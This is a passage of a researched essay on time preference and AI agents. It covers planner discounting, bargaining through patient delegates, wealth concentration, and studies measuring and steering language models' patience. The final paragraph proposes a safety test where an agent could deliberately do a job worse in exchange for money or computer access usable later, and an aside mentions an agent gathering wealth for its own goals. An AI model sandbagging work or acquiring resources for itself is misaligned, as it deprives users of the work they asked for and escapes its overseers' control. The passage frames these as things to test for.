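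Suppose two families have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.90, each family has a weight of one half, and a planner tries to compromise at 0.95. Next period, the planner should give the patient family's tastes a weight of 0.475. But the patient parent's concern already accounts for 0.495, so the child's own weight would have to be −0.02, which means the planner would count the child's wishes against the child.

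How patient the planner must be depends partly on whether the families want different things, say woodland and roads. If everyone had the same tastes, the planner could offset the patient parent's concern for the future with the impatient parent's lack of it. Feng and Ke show that over a finite horizon the planner would then only have to be more patient than the least patient person. They consider identical tastes unrealistic, and even a slight difference restores the stricter requirement.

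One could object that the number of patient people makes no difference. If one person in a million has a discount factor of 0.999, the planner has to be more patient than that, even though the other 999,999 may find its decisions absurd. Some economists, such as Stephen Marglin, would not count the unborn at all, because they think a government should act only on the preferences of people alive today. Leaving out the unborn would also remove Feng and Ke's reason for making the planner so patient.

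It is easier to drop the assumption that the planner must discount exponentially. Lattimore and Hutter showed that a planner can keep to its plans without a constant rate, and it can respect everyone's wishes by shifting the weights between people. But dropping this assumption changes less than it seems to, because a group's rate drifts towards that of its most patient member anyway, as it does in the couple's average and the family trust. The critic can justify being more impatient about the next few decades, but not about the distant future.

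Real generations may not follow any such plan. Millner and Heal imagine a country that finds a vast oil deposit and decides in each period how much to extract. Each new generation is likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh and ignore the weights its grandparents reached. An agent that runs a trust can do better, because the deed can specify how to treat unborn beneficiaries.

### One client with several selves

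Most personal agents will serve one person, and whether these results apply depends on how that person discounts. Someone who discounts at a steady 3% a year doesn't disagree with their later selves about the future, so there are no differing rates to combine, and the theorems give an agent no reason to correct that person's impatience.

Someone with present bias has selves who disagree, because each wants extra weight on its own present. Feng and Ke point out that the later generations in their model can be read as one person's future selves. If a client has a present bias of 0.8 and a long-run discount factor of 0.97 a year, an agent that discounts exponentially and respects all her selves must use a factor above 0.97. For example, it could use 0.975 by giving next year's self about a fifth of the weight of today's self, and the self after that about a twenty-fifth.

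The agent should remove her present bias completely, but it can leave almost all of her steady 3% impatience in place. Caplin and Leahy favor more patience because they also count how later selves feel about the past, which Feng and Ke's main model leaves out.

A person can also have several motives. Jackson and Yariv suggest that present bias may arise because people combine motives with different discount rates, and the Procrastinator's Peril equally describes one person who wants both to rest and to get things done. If present bias does arise this way, an agent could in principle keep its client to a consistent plan by shifting the weights between the two motives.

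An agent with shifting weights and no resets would be a bad assistant, though, because it would allow its client one day off and then schedule work for the rest of her life. Bertha has a fair complaint if the planner gives her savings to Ada, but a client who rested on the day she installed her agent still has a claim to rest next month. Pitis describes another remedy that suits this client better, which is to return the weights to their starting values at regular intervals. With a reset every seven days, she would play for one day a week and work for six.

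## What patient agents do to bargaining and wealth

An agent's patience also affects people it does not work for. When it settles a client's insurance claim or sells her house, the amount paid depends partly on how long each side will hold out. A client who wants money soon bargains from a weak position and may do better with an agent more patient than she is. So even on the deferential view, an agent need not bargain at the client's own discount rate, because another rate may get her more of what she wants.

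### Why the patient side gets more

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two people bargaining over how to divide a sum of money. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes the next offer. Neither gets anything until they agree, and both lose by waiting. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a person's share by their discount factor, which is δ₁ for the first proposer and δ₂ for the other.

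Let x be the share the first side keeps when it proposes, and y the share the second side keeps when it proposes. The second side can always reject an offer and keep y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to it now. The first side therefore offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Together these give

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

| First proposer's factor | Other side's factor | First proposer's share |
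|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 52.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 91.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% |

*Information Bargaining* (2025) notes that in this solution the two sides agree in the first round. The patient side gains from being able to wait but never has to. So if a client with a discount factor of 0.90 sends an agent with a factor of 0.99, her share rises from about 53% to 92%, and she gets the money immediately.

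The other side has the same incentive. If both send patient agents, the split is nearly even again. Neither could safely send an agent as impatient as itself, because that agent would get only about 9% against a patient one. A neutral agent, with a factor of 1, would take everything from any impatient opponent. Between two neutral agents, the formula gives 0/0. Neither loses anything by waiting, so any split is possible, and a deadline or a sense of fairness has to settle it.

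In the model, the length of a round hardly matters once rounds are short. The first side's share is then close to ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), so an agent that discounts at 1% a year gets about 91% of the money against one that discounts at 10%, even if they exchange offers every second. This is hard to believe, because a second's delay barely reduces the money's value at either rate, and only a very single-minded opponent would give up most of the money to avoid it.

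### When a patient delegate helps

A delegate's patience improves the other side's offers only if the other side knows about it. Economists who study delegation have long recognised that secret instructions have little effect. If an insurer can't see what a client told her agent, its offers can't depend on those instructions, so her best secret instruction is to accept any offer worth accepting at her own discount rate. The insurer can work this out, so it will ignore an agent that merely claims to be patient.

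Showing the insurer the agent's instructions may not be enough, because the client might change them. If she can at any time tell the agent to settle, the insurer can wait for her to lose patience. Showing the instructions works best when she gives up the power to intervene during that negotiation.

A client can get a similar effect from a human delegate through pay. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, finds that the best contract gives the delegate a small share of any deal and a high reward for failing to reach one. With an AI agent, the client could set the discount factor directly and let the other side inspect it.

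If the bluff fails, the client bears the loss. Suppose $100,000 is in dispute, each round takes a year, and the insurer offers $50,000. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects to get $60,000 by holding out for five years. It values that at about $57,100, so it turns down the offer. The client, with a factor of 0.90, values the later sum at only about $35,400, so by her own standards the agent has cost her over $14,000.

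A client who can borrow cheaply against the claim is better able to use a patient agent, since she can spend some of the money while the agent waits. A client who can't borrow may need a patient agent most but be least able to go without the money during the wait.

### What experiments have found

Human bargainers respond to patience, but much less than the bargainers in Rubinstein's model. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, had people bargain in a single session but delayed their payments by a week or a month for every rejected offer. Everyone knew which delay each side faced. The players with weekly delays did better, but by less than 3.5% of the money on average, and about half of opening offers were equal splits.

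The rules of the game partly explain the small effect. Each rejection also carried a 25% chance of ending the game, which made everybody keen to settle. Under these rules, Rubinstein's formula predicts a gap of only about 3 percentage points for people who discount at 30% a year without present bias.

In another version of the experiment, both sides faced weekly delays, but one side's payments all came an extra week late, and that side got better terms. With exponential discounting the extra week should have made no difference, so Kim and colleagues conclude that people anticipate and exploit others' temptation to take immediate money. An agent without present bias would protect its client from this exploitation, even if it copied her long-run impatience exactly.

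Field evidence is consistent with this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But Kim and colleagues consider such evidence only weak support, since patient people may differ from impatient ones in other ways.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the most direct test with AI agents, covering 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how much customers were likely to want, but in the main experiments both agents knew both discount factors. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains from the deal.

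| Buyer's and seller's factors | Theory | Models bargaining with copies of themselves | Top models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |

Patience clearly affected the split, though all nine models stayed closer to equal shares than theory predicts. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the variation in shares that their design explains. But the design explains only about 15% of the total variation, so a client should not expect the patience setting to decide any particular deal.

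The models also took about three rounds to agree, while the theory predicts 1.25. If each round really cost a client 10% of the deal's value, the extra rounds would destroy about a fifth of that value. In practice, a round between two agents takes seconds unless someone has to approve each offer.

Liang and Xu therefore distinguish the client's real patience from the patience she gives her agent, and test whether the two should match. They hold the opponent's discount factor at 0.9 and judge each result by the client's real discount factor.

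When the client's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers with a factor of 0.9, as the theory of delegation suggests. As buyers, three models did best with more patience than the client had, two with less and four with the same. When the client's real factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers by matching it, but five did better as buyers with less patience. Liang and Xu tested no factor above 0.9, so these clients could not send a more patient agent.

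These results suggest tuning an agent's patience to its role and testing how it performs, rather than always making it as patient as possible. Newer versions of the nine models may need different settings. The experiment also truthfully told every agent its opponent's setting, whereas agents in real negotiations would have to find this out and believe what they learned.

Privately telling an agent to be tough may achieve little. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for a week, and the models struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered more. Across four versions of the market, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. People with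 the weaker model did not seem to notice. If a patience setting gave one side a similar advantage, the other side might not notice either.

Agents on the market can also affect people who don't use them. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used results from 80,100 simulated games to work out which models each side would choose as its delegate. Making a new model available often helped one side and hurt the other. In one case, it raised one side's payoff from 0.49 to 0.52 and cut the other's from 0.50 to 0.46. Neither side used the new model, but a regulator had changed the rules to prevent the harm the model would have done.

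Many people may not want to give up control to an AI. In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that acted for them, though the AI that acted for them produced the largest gains. An adviser can't convince the other side that its client will hold out, even if it tells her to.

### How patience compounds

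A patient bargainer gets a larger share of one deal, but a patient saver's advantage grows every year. By the Ramsey rule, spending from an account grows at a yearly rate of

g = (r − ρ)/η.

With a return of 5% and η = 1, spending grows by 4% a year if the agent's pure time preference is 1%, and by 1% a year if it is 4%. If two such accounts both start by paying out $40,000 a year, then after a century the more patient agent's account will pay out about $2.2 million a year and the other about $109,000, a ratio of 20.

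The comparison makes patience look better than it is, though, because the patient account must start with four times as much money. Like the two branches of the family trust, each account pays out a yearly share equal to its discount rate, so the patient one needs $4 million to pay $40,000 and the impatient one needs $1 million. If both start with $1 million, the patient account pays only $10,000 in the first year, and its payments take 46 years to catch up. A client who opened it at 45 would be 91 by then. After a century, the patient account pays five times as much as the impatient one and is worth 20 times as much.

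### Why the most patient household ends up with the capital

Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving ends by conjecturing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) works out a version of this conjecture in which households can own capital but can't borrow.

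Suppose three households have pure time preferences of 2%, 3% and 5%. A household tends to save while the return on capital is above its rate and to spend its savings once the return falls below it. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less output, so the return falls. When it drops below 5%, the most impatient household runs down its savings, and below 3% the next one does too. The economy can settle only when the return reaches 2%. By then the most patient household owns all the capital and the other two live on their wages.

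The ban on borrowing protects the impatient. Truman Bewley showed that if households can borrow freely against their future wages, everyone but the most patient eventually consumes nothing, because they have already promised all their income to lenders (recounted in Mitra and Sorger 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*).

Mitra and Sorger also prove that, under the ban, the most patient household owns everything after some finite time if time runs continuously. When time is divided into separate periods, wealth keeps moving around in some examples, and in one the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

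All these models need the strong assumptions that a fixed set of households lives forever, each with a constant discount rate, and that they all foresee future prices and earn the same return. The models also give little indication of how long the process takes, which depends on the gap between households' discount rates. With η = 1, the ratio of two households' spending doubles about every 23 years if their rates differ by 3 percentage points, but takes nearly 700 years to double if they differ by a tenth of a point.

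Real families break most of the assumptions. A thrifty founder dies, the estate is divided, and some of the heirs spend their share. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, consider this one of the main reasons family fortunes have not grown without limit. They also observe that complex trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly, and that AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than human ones. A trust run by such an agent could outlive every heir and keep the same discount rate throughout, much like the households in Becker's model.

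Ownership of wealth can spread when new people keep joining an economy. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies the case where newcomers arrive with no wealth. Existing savers have to keep accumulating capital to equip them, and will do so only if the return stays above the lowest discount rate, which is that of the most patient people. If the return stays far enough above it, less patient people also save and own part of the wealth. Otherwise the most patient own everything. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy towards shared ownership.

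A tax on returns prevents the most patient household from owning everything only if the tax is progressive. If the government takes half of everyone's return, the most patient household in the example keeps saving until the return before tax is 4%, which leaves it with the 2% it requires. It still owns everything, and there is less capital for others to work with. If the rate is instead 50% on the largest fortunes and 25% on smaller ones, then at a return of 4% the household that requires 2% keeps 2% and the one that requires 3% keeps 3%, so both are willing to hold the wealth they have.

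### If agents managed most savings patiently

Patient agents would also lower the return everyone earns on capital. With growth of 2% a year and η = 1, the long-run return is 6% if savers have a pure time preference of 4%, and 3% if agents save for them at 1%. If capital receives a third of income and wears out at 5% a year, the lower return gives each worker about 61% more capital and raises wages by about 17%. But the economy has to invest about 29% of output instead of 21%.

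In an economy that still needs workers, people who live on their wages benefit from other people's patience. It is less good for savers, because waiting for 5% returns stops working once enough agents do it. The full effect would also require agents to manage money across generations, since people mostly spend their retirement savings before they die.

Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI would stop workers from benefiting when the rich save. At present, those savings fund extra machines, which become less useful when there are too few people to operate them, so returns fall and wages rise. If robots could do all the work, they would stay useful however many there were, so returns need not fall and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

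According to the economist Takashi Hayashi, the standard theory of saving implies that if the interest rate stays constant, some households' wealth grows without limit and the rest fall towards subsistence. In a fully automated economy, impatient households could not rely on wages. Trammell and Patel expect that a family that had spent its capital would have almost no way to recover.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economist's reply, objects that this outcome requires an extreme assumption: however much capital people accumulate, its return must exceed the rate at which it wears out plus the return savers require for waiting. Patient agents would make this condition easier to meet. If capital wears out at 5% a year, savers who require 4% need it to produce at least 9%, while agents that require 1% need only 6%. The more patient the agents, the further accumulation can go before it stops,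 whether or not Trammell and Patel are right about robots.

### Whose values decide the future

In the online debate about machine values, someone asked a defender of a 1% discount rate whether they had considered that people with lower rates would determine almost the entire future. The defender said yes, and that this was one reason to make machines impatient. Trammell and Patel make a similar economic argument that wealth in an automated world eventually goes to those who start out richest, are most patient, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue this way.

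There is a good reply in the case of an agent that works for a living client. The money is hers, so she can withdraw it and spend it. Suppose two clients each have $1 million that earns 5%, and their agents pay out 1% a year. If one of them takes out another 3% each year to travel, her account grows no faster than one managed at 4%. Her own choices set the effective discount rate, and the agent's patience was only a default. (An agent that gathers wealth for its own goals is another matter, and there patience is only part of the danger.)

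But the reply protects clients' freedom more than it changes the overall outcome. Clients who leave their agents alone will own a growing share of all wealth, and those who make withdrawals will own less, even if they are all doing what they want. Many people also keep defaults without thinking about them, as the employees in the pension studies did. The designers of their agents would then have some influence over who is rich in a hundred years, though nobody chose that result.

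The reply also fails when nobody can withdraw the money. A perpetual trust continues to serve its founder's values after the founder dies, and the heirs can't end that by spending the money. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this rule would hardly limit their growth if returns were many times higher. At a return of 20%, the assets of a foundation that spends 5% a year still double in about five years.

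Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Countries would have to coordinate the tax because owners can move their investments abroad. Trammell and Patel also suggest minimum spending rates for rich individuals and perhaps maximum rates for people at risk of spending everything they have.

The founder of a trust doesn't have to wait for any of this. She can have an agent manage the money patiently for her grandchildren and still, as Franklin did, require everything to be paid out by a certain date.

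## What time preferences current AI models show and whether they can be set

A founder who wants an agent to manage money patiently until a certain date needs a way to set its time preference. Most such agents run on language models, which learn from human writing and then from ratings of their answers. This training may give a model a time preference that nobody chose. Researchers have mostly tried to measure it by asking models the questions that psychologists ask people.

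### From impatient answers to patient ones

The earliest results suggested that language models are impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found OpenAI's GPT models less patient than people. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered several models sums of up to $1,000 after delays of one month to 50 years. They gave each model 217 choices, repeating each choice 100 times, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers. Every model they tested discounted the future more steeply than people do.

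More recent tests mostly find the opposite. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models clustered at the patient end. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model, had discount factors above 1, so they would turn down $100 today for slightly less later. That is a mistake at any level of patience, because one could take the $100 today and save it until later.

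*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard set of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum days or months later. It reports discount rates (k) below 0.005 a day for the models and about 0.013 for people, which is three to eight times higher. $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today at the human rate and about $87 at a rate of 0.005.

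Even these models are patient only by comparison. If we extend the curve to a full year, a k of 0.005 removes about 65% of a reward's value, and one-eighth of the human rate still removes about 37%. An agent that managed a pension this way would spend nearly all of it early. However, the questionnaire covers only about six months, so extending the curve to a year may not be justified.

These studies put different questions to different models, so they don't establish that models have become more patient over time.

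*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined how the value models place on money changes with delay. Models chose between $1,000 now and anything from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model would choose half the time. If that sum is $2,000, money at that delay counts for half as much as money now. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

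Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbolic discount curve can be steep. With a discount parameter of k = 1 per month, a reward keeps less than 2% of its value after 60 months. More worryingly, an agent that acted on a hyperbolic curve would abandon its own plans. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so their trend doesn't cover those models.

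### Answers that follow no rule

Many models may have no time preference. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave small and mid-sized open models choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later sum was larger. Someone with ordinary time preferences wants a bigger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the reverse, accepting a smaller premium for a longer wait. The somewhat larger Qwen3-8B showed the ordinary pattern most clearly.

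Researchers can calculate a discount rate from almost any set of answers, including random ones, so a measured rate means little unless they also check that the answers follow a pattern.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a different check on a newer version of Qwen3-4B. In 960 prompts, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also gave a deadline. When it was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so patience was irrelevant. For example, someone who needs a house deposit in three years can't use money that arrives in ten.

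The model still picked the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared and hardly at all on the size of the later payment. Of the 29 other models tested, several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, made the coherent choice 95–100% of the time. But the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. This is most concerning for developers who run agents on small models to save money.

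### From a questionnaire to months of decisions

Even orderly answers to questions about money may reveal little about what an agent will do over months. The answers may only reflect what the model knows about interest rates, since anyone who can borrow and lend should discount money at the market rate. Models also know the experiments that such questions come from. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found references to well-known economic results in the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They warn that a model may be responding like an economics student who recognises the question.

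Another reason is that an agent's decisions build on each other. If it spends too much in March, it has less to work with in April, whereas an answer on a questionnaire doesn't change the options in later questions. Cook and colleagues therefore also tested models on job search. In the standard problem, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period and either takes the job for good or waits for another offer. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 and the worker has no other income. A worker with a discount factor of 0.90 per period should accept anything above about $63,000, while one with a factor of 0.99 should hold out for about $87,000. The offers someone accepts therefore show how patient they are without asking them directly.

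Cook and colleagues found that stable preferences explained the models' choices about time less well than their choices in simple games about dividing money. Attempts to change the models' time preferences also worked less well. The researchers tested mainly open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, so larger models may have more stable preferences.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), the most informative study of advice to clients, tests models on a task much closer to a financial agent's work. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated 1,000 people who follow a model's advice every year from age 22 until death, through pay rises, job losses and market crashes. Each year the simulation sent the model a request written by someone of similar age and income, with the numbers changed to fit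 the simulated person.

The discount factor summarises the advice. It is the value that would lead a person in a standard economic model of saving to build up similar wealth before retirement. The economic model accounts for the chance of death separately, so this factor reflects pure time preference. The last column applies it to the earlier choice between 1,000 units of well-being now and a certain benefit in twenty years.

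| Model | Who wrote the requests | Yearly discount factor | Would give up 1,000 units now for anything above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Ordinary people | 1.034 | 512 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Ordinary people | 1.032 | 533 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary people | 1.054 | 349 |
| GPT-5.2 | The researchers | 0.990 | 1,223 |

A neutral agent would require more than 1,000. The advice given in response to ordinary people's requests was therefore more patient than neutral, because it treated later well-being as more valuable simply for coming later. Hardly anyone would choose this preference for a client. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the AI models may recommend a high savings target because people tend to fall short of their targets, or that the economic model omits people's wish to leave money to heirs.

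Much of the apparent patience probably comes from rules of thumb. Nearly a third of the saving rates GPT-5.2 recommended were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were 4% of assets or less, in line with a popular rule among financial advisers. The advice was also not consistently patient. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, following the advice cut their spending by a similar percentage, even though they had savings to draw on. In the economic model, people with the same estimated preferences barely cut back. So 1.034 is a better summary of how much wealth the advice produces than of any preference GPT-5.2 has.

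The researchers' own request set out the person's finances in full and asked for life-cycle planning. Rewriting the request this way reduced the discount factor from 1.034 to 0.990, a change of more than four percentage points in the yearly rate. That is more than the difference between a neutral agent and a client who discounts at 3%.

### Asking a model to be patient

The simplest way for a client to set an agent's patience is to tell it what she wants. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on lists of choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. The test could measure discount factors only from 0.62 to 0.95. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini moved across much of this range, while the other ten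 moved far less. Some of those ten, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

The two responsive models also waited more when told they were a finance minister and less when told they were living through a national disaster. They adapted only partly to other identities, such as being a man or a woman. No model changed its choices when told it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe.

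The test is coarse, and its stakes are small. A model gets the highest score if it prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents now, but it could do so while discounting money by almost 5% every four weeks, which is about half over a year. The test therefore can't distinguish a neutral client from one who is extremely impatient by the standards of a savings plan.

It is also not obvious that a model should adapt to where someone lives. An agent that assumed a client was impatient because she lived in Iran would be stereotyping her. To copy her time preferences, it would have to consider what she herself wants. Choukhmane and colleagues found a related problem with investment risk. GPT-5.2 recommended more diversified shares when they labelled a request as coming from a man than when they labelled it as coming from a woman.

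Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent follows a client's stated discount rate when it saves, spends or makes health decisions for her. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, models got better terms when they had a higher discount factor. But that factor was a rule of the game that made late deals worth less, so a model could account for it without deferring to anyone's time preferences.

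With a small change, Choukhmane and colleagues' method could provide the missing test. Researchers could add a sentence to half the requests, saying that the client discounts her own future well-being at 5% a year and doesn't want to be talked out of it. If the agent adopts her rate, the estimated discount factor should fall to about 0.95. If the factor stays above 1, the agent is applying its own default instead.

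### Changing the model itself

Developers with access to a model's internals have other options. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the activations that affect choices between short-term and long-term options in Qwen3-4B. They copied activations from one prompt into another with a different time horizon and checked whether the model's choice changed. This and other methods pointed to the upper half of the network, layers 17 to 35.

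The researchers then tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations while it answers. The pattern came from the difference between activations for short-term and long-term answers. Adding it made long-term answers more likely, and subtracting it made short-term answers more likely. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 1.2:1 to about 4:1. When the model wrote freely, its answers also shifted between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategy.

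Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse. The layer where the researchers could most accurately read the model's time preference was a poor place to change it, so a developer who can detect impatience can't necessarily correct it at the same point. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their evidence for steering suggestive. They tested one small model on one kind of financial choice, and did not test an agent that takes many steps. Steering only made the model more or less patient, so a developer could not use it to set a specific discount rate, such as 3% a year.

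Further training may allow preferences to be set more precisely. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched the targets. The same method might work for patience, though they did not try it. They also found that moving an option to a different place in the list could change how strongly models favoured it. This would matter most when two options were nearly equal, as they often are when an agent chooses between slightly more now and slightly more later.

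Changing a model's patience could also change its attitude to risk. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that risk and time preferences are connected inside the models they studied. A developer who made a savings agent more patient would therefore need to check whether it also took bigger gambles.

### Why the training discount factor is something else

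The discount factor in reinforcement learning, γ, controls how training assigns credit to actions, so developers can't simply set it to match a client's time preferences. If a reward arrives n steps after an action, the training algorithm multiplies it by γⁿ when it works out how much that action contributed. A step may be a fragment of a word or a click on a web page, and it has no fixed duration. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of its value, although an agent might take 500 steps in an afternoon.

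Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to write a thirty-year savings plan, which an actuary then grades. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, the grade is discounted to about 74% of its value at the first step. A grader who likes large retirement balances will train the agent to be patient even if γ is low. If users rate the agent higher for telling them they can afford a new car, training may make it impatient even at γ = 1.

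A model's answers about time are also different from its own goals. It may choose $110 next month over $100 today because careful people in its training data did so, or because a grader preferred that answer. In either case, we can't tell from its answer whether the model would act now to protect something it wants next year, which is what matters for safety. None of the experiments described here varied γ during training and then measured the model's choices, so the connection between γ and those choices remains largely theoretical.

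### What each proposal would need

To copy a client's time preferences, an agent has to learn her discount rate, apply it to decisions about both money and health, and keep to it for years without adding its own patience or impatience. There is some encouraging evidence that models can learn people's preferences. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans choose between life stories that differed in factors such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model that always chose what most people prefer could do this too, since the majority's choice is a better predictor than one stranger's. Such a model would fail clients whose patience is unusual, for whom copying matters most.

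An agent that corrects a client's impatience but still plans around her lifespan needs to be patient and to consider how long she is likely to live. Models' advice is already more patient than this requires, but it doesn't account enough for lifespan. A woman of 85 has about a 7% chance of dying within a year, so if she withdraws at most 4% of her savings annually, she will probably leave most of them unspent. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to choose investments for 1,000 invented clients. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the power to predict the recommendations, and age and investment timeline mattered much less. GPT-5.4 took more of the client's circumstances into account. Ross and Lo studied which assets to hold, but deciding how fast to spend them may be harder.

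In response to the researchers' request, GPT-5.2 gave advice that was close to neutral between earlier and later years of one person's life, with an implied impatience of about 1% a year. Full neutrality also covers heirs and people not yet born, and none of these studies measured how a model weighs a client's spending against that of heirs or future people. A trustee would need full neutrality and a rate that doesn't change with the wording of the request.

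The safety proposal is the most demanding and has the least evidence behind it. A developer would have to limit how far ahead the agent's own goals reach, and the limit would have to hold while the agent used tools and worked unsupervised. Steering a small model towards short-term answers shows much less than that. A better test would give an agent a job that ends on Friday and a chance to do it slightly worse in exchange for money or computer access that it could use only from Saturday. A myopic agent would turn the chance down, even when it had no reason to think anyone was watching.
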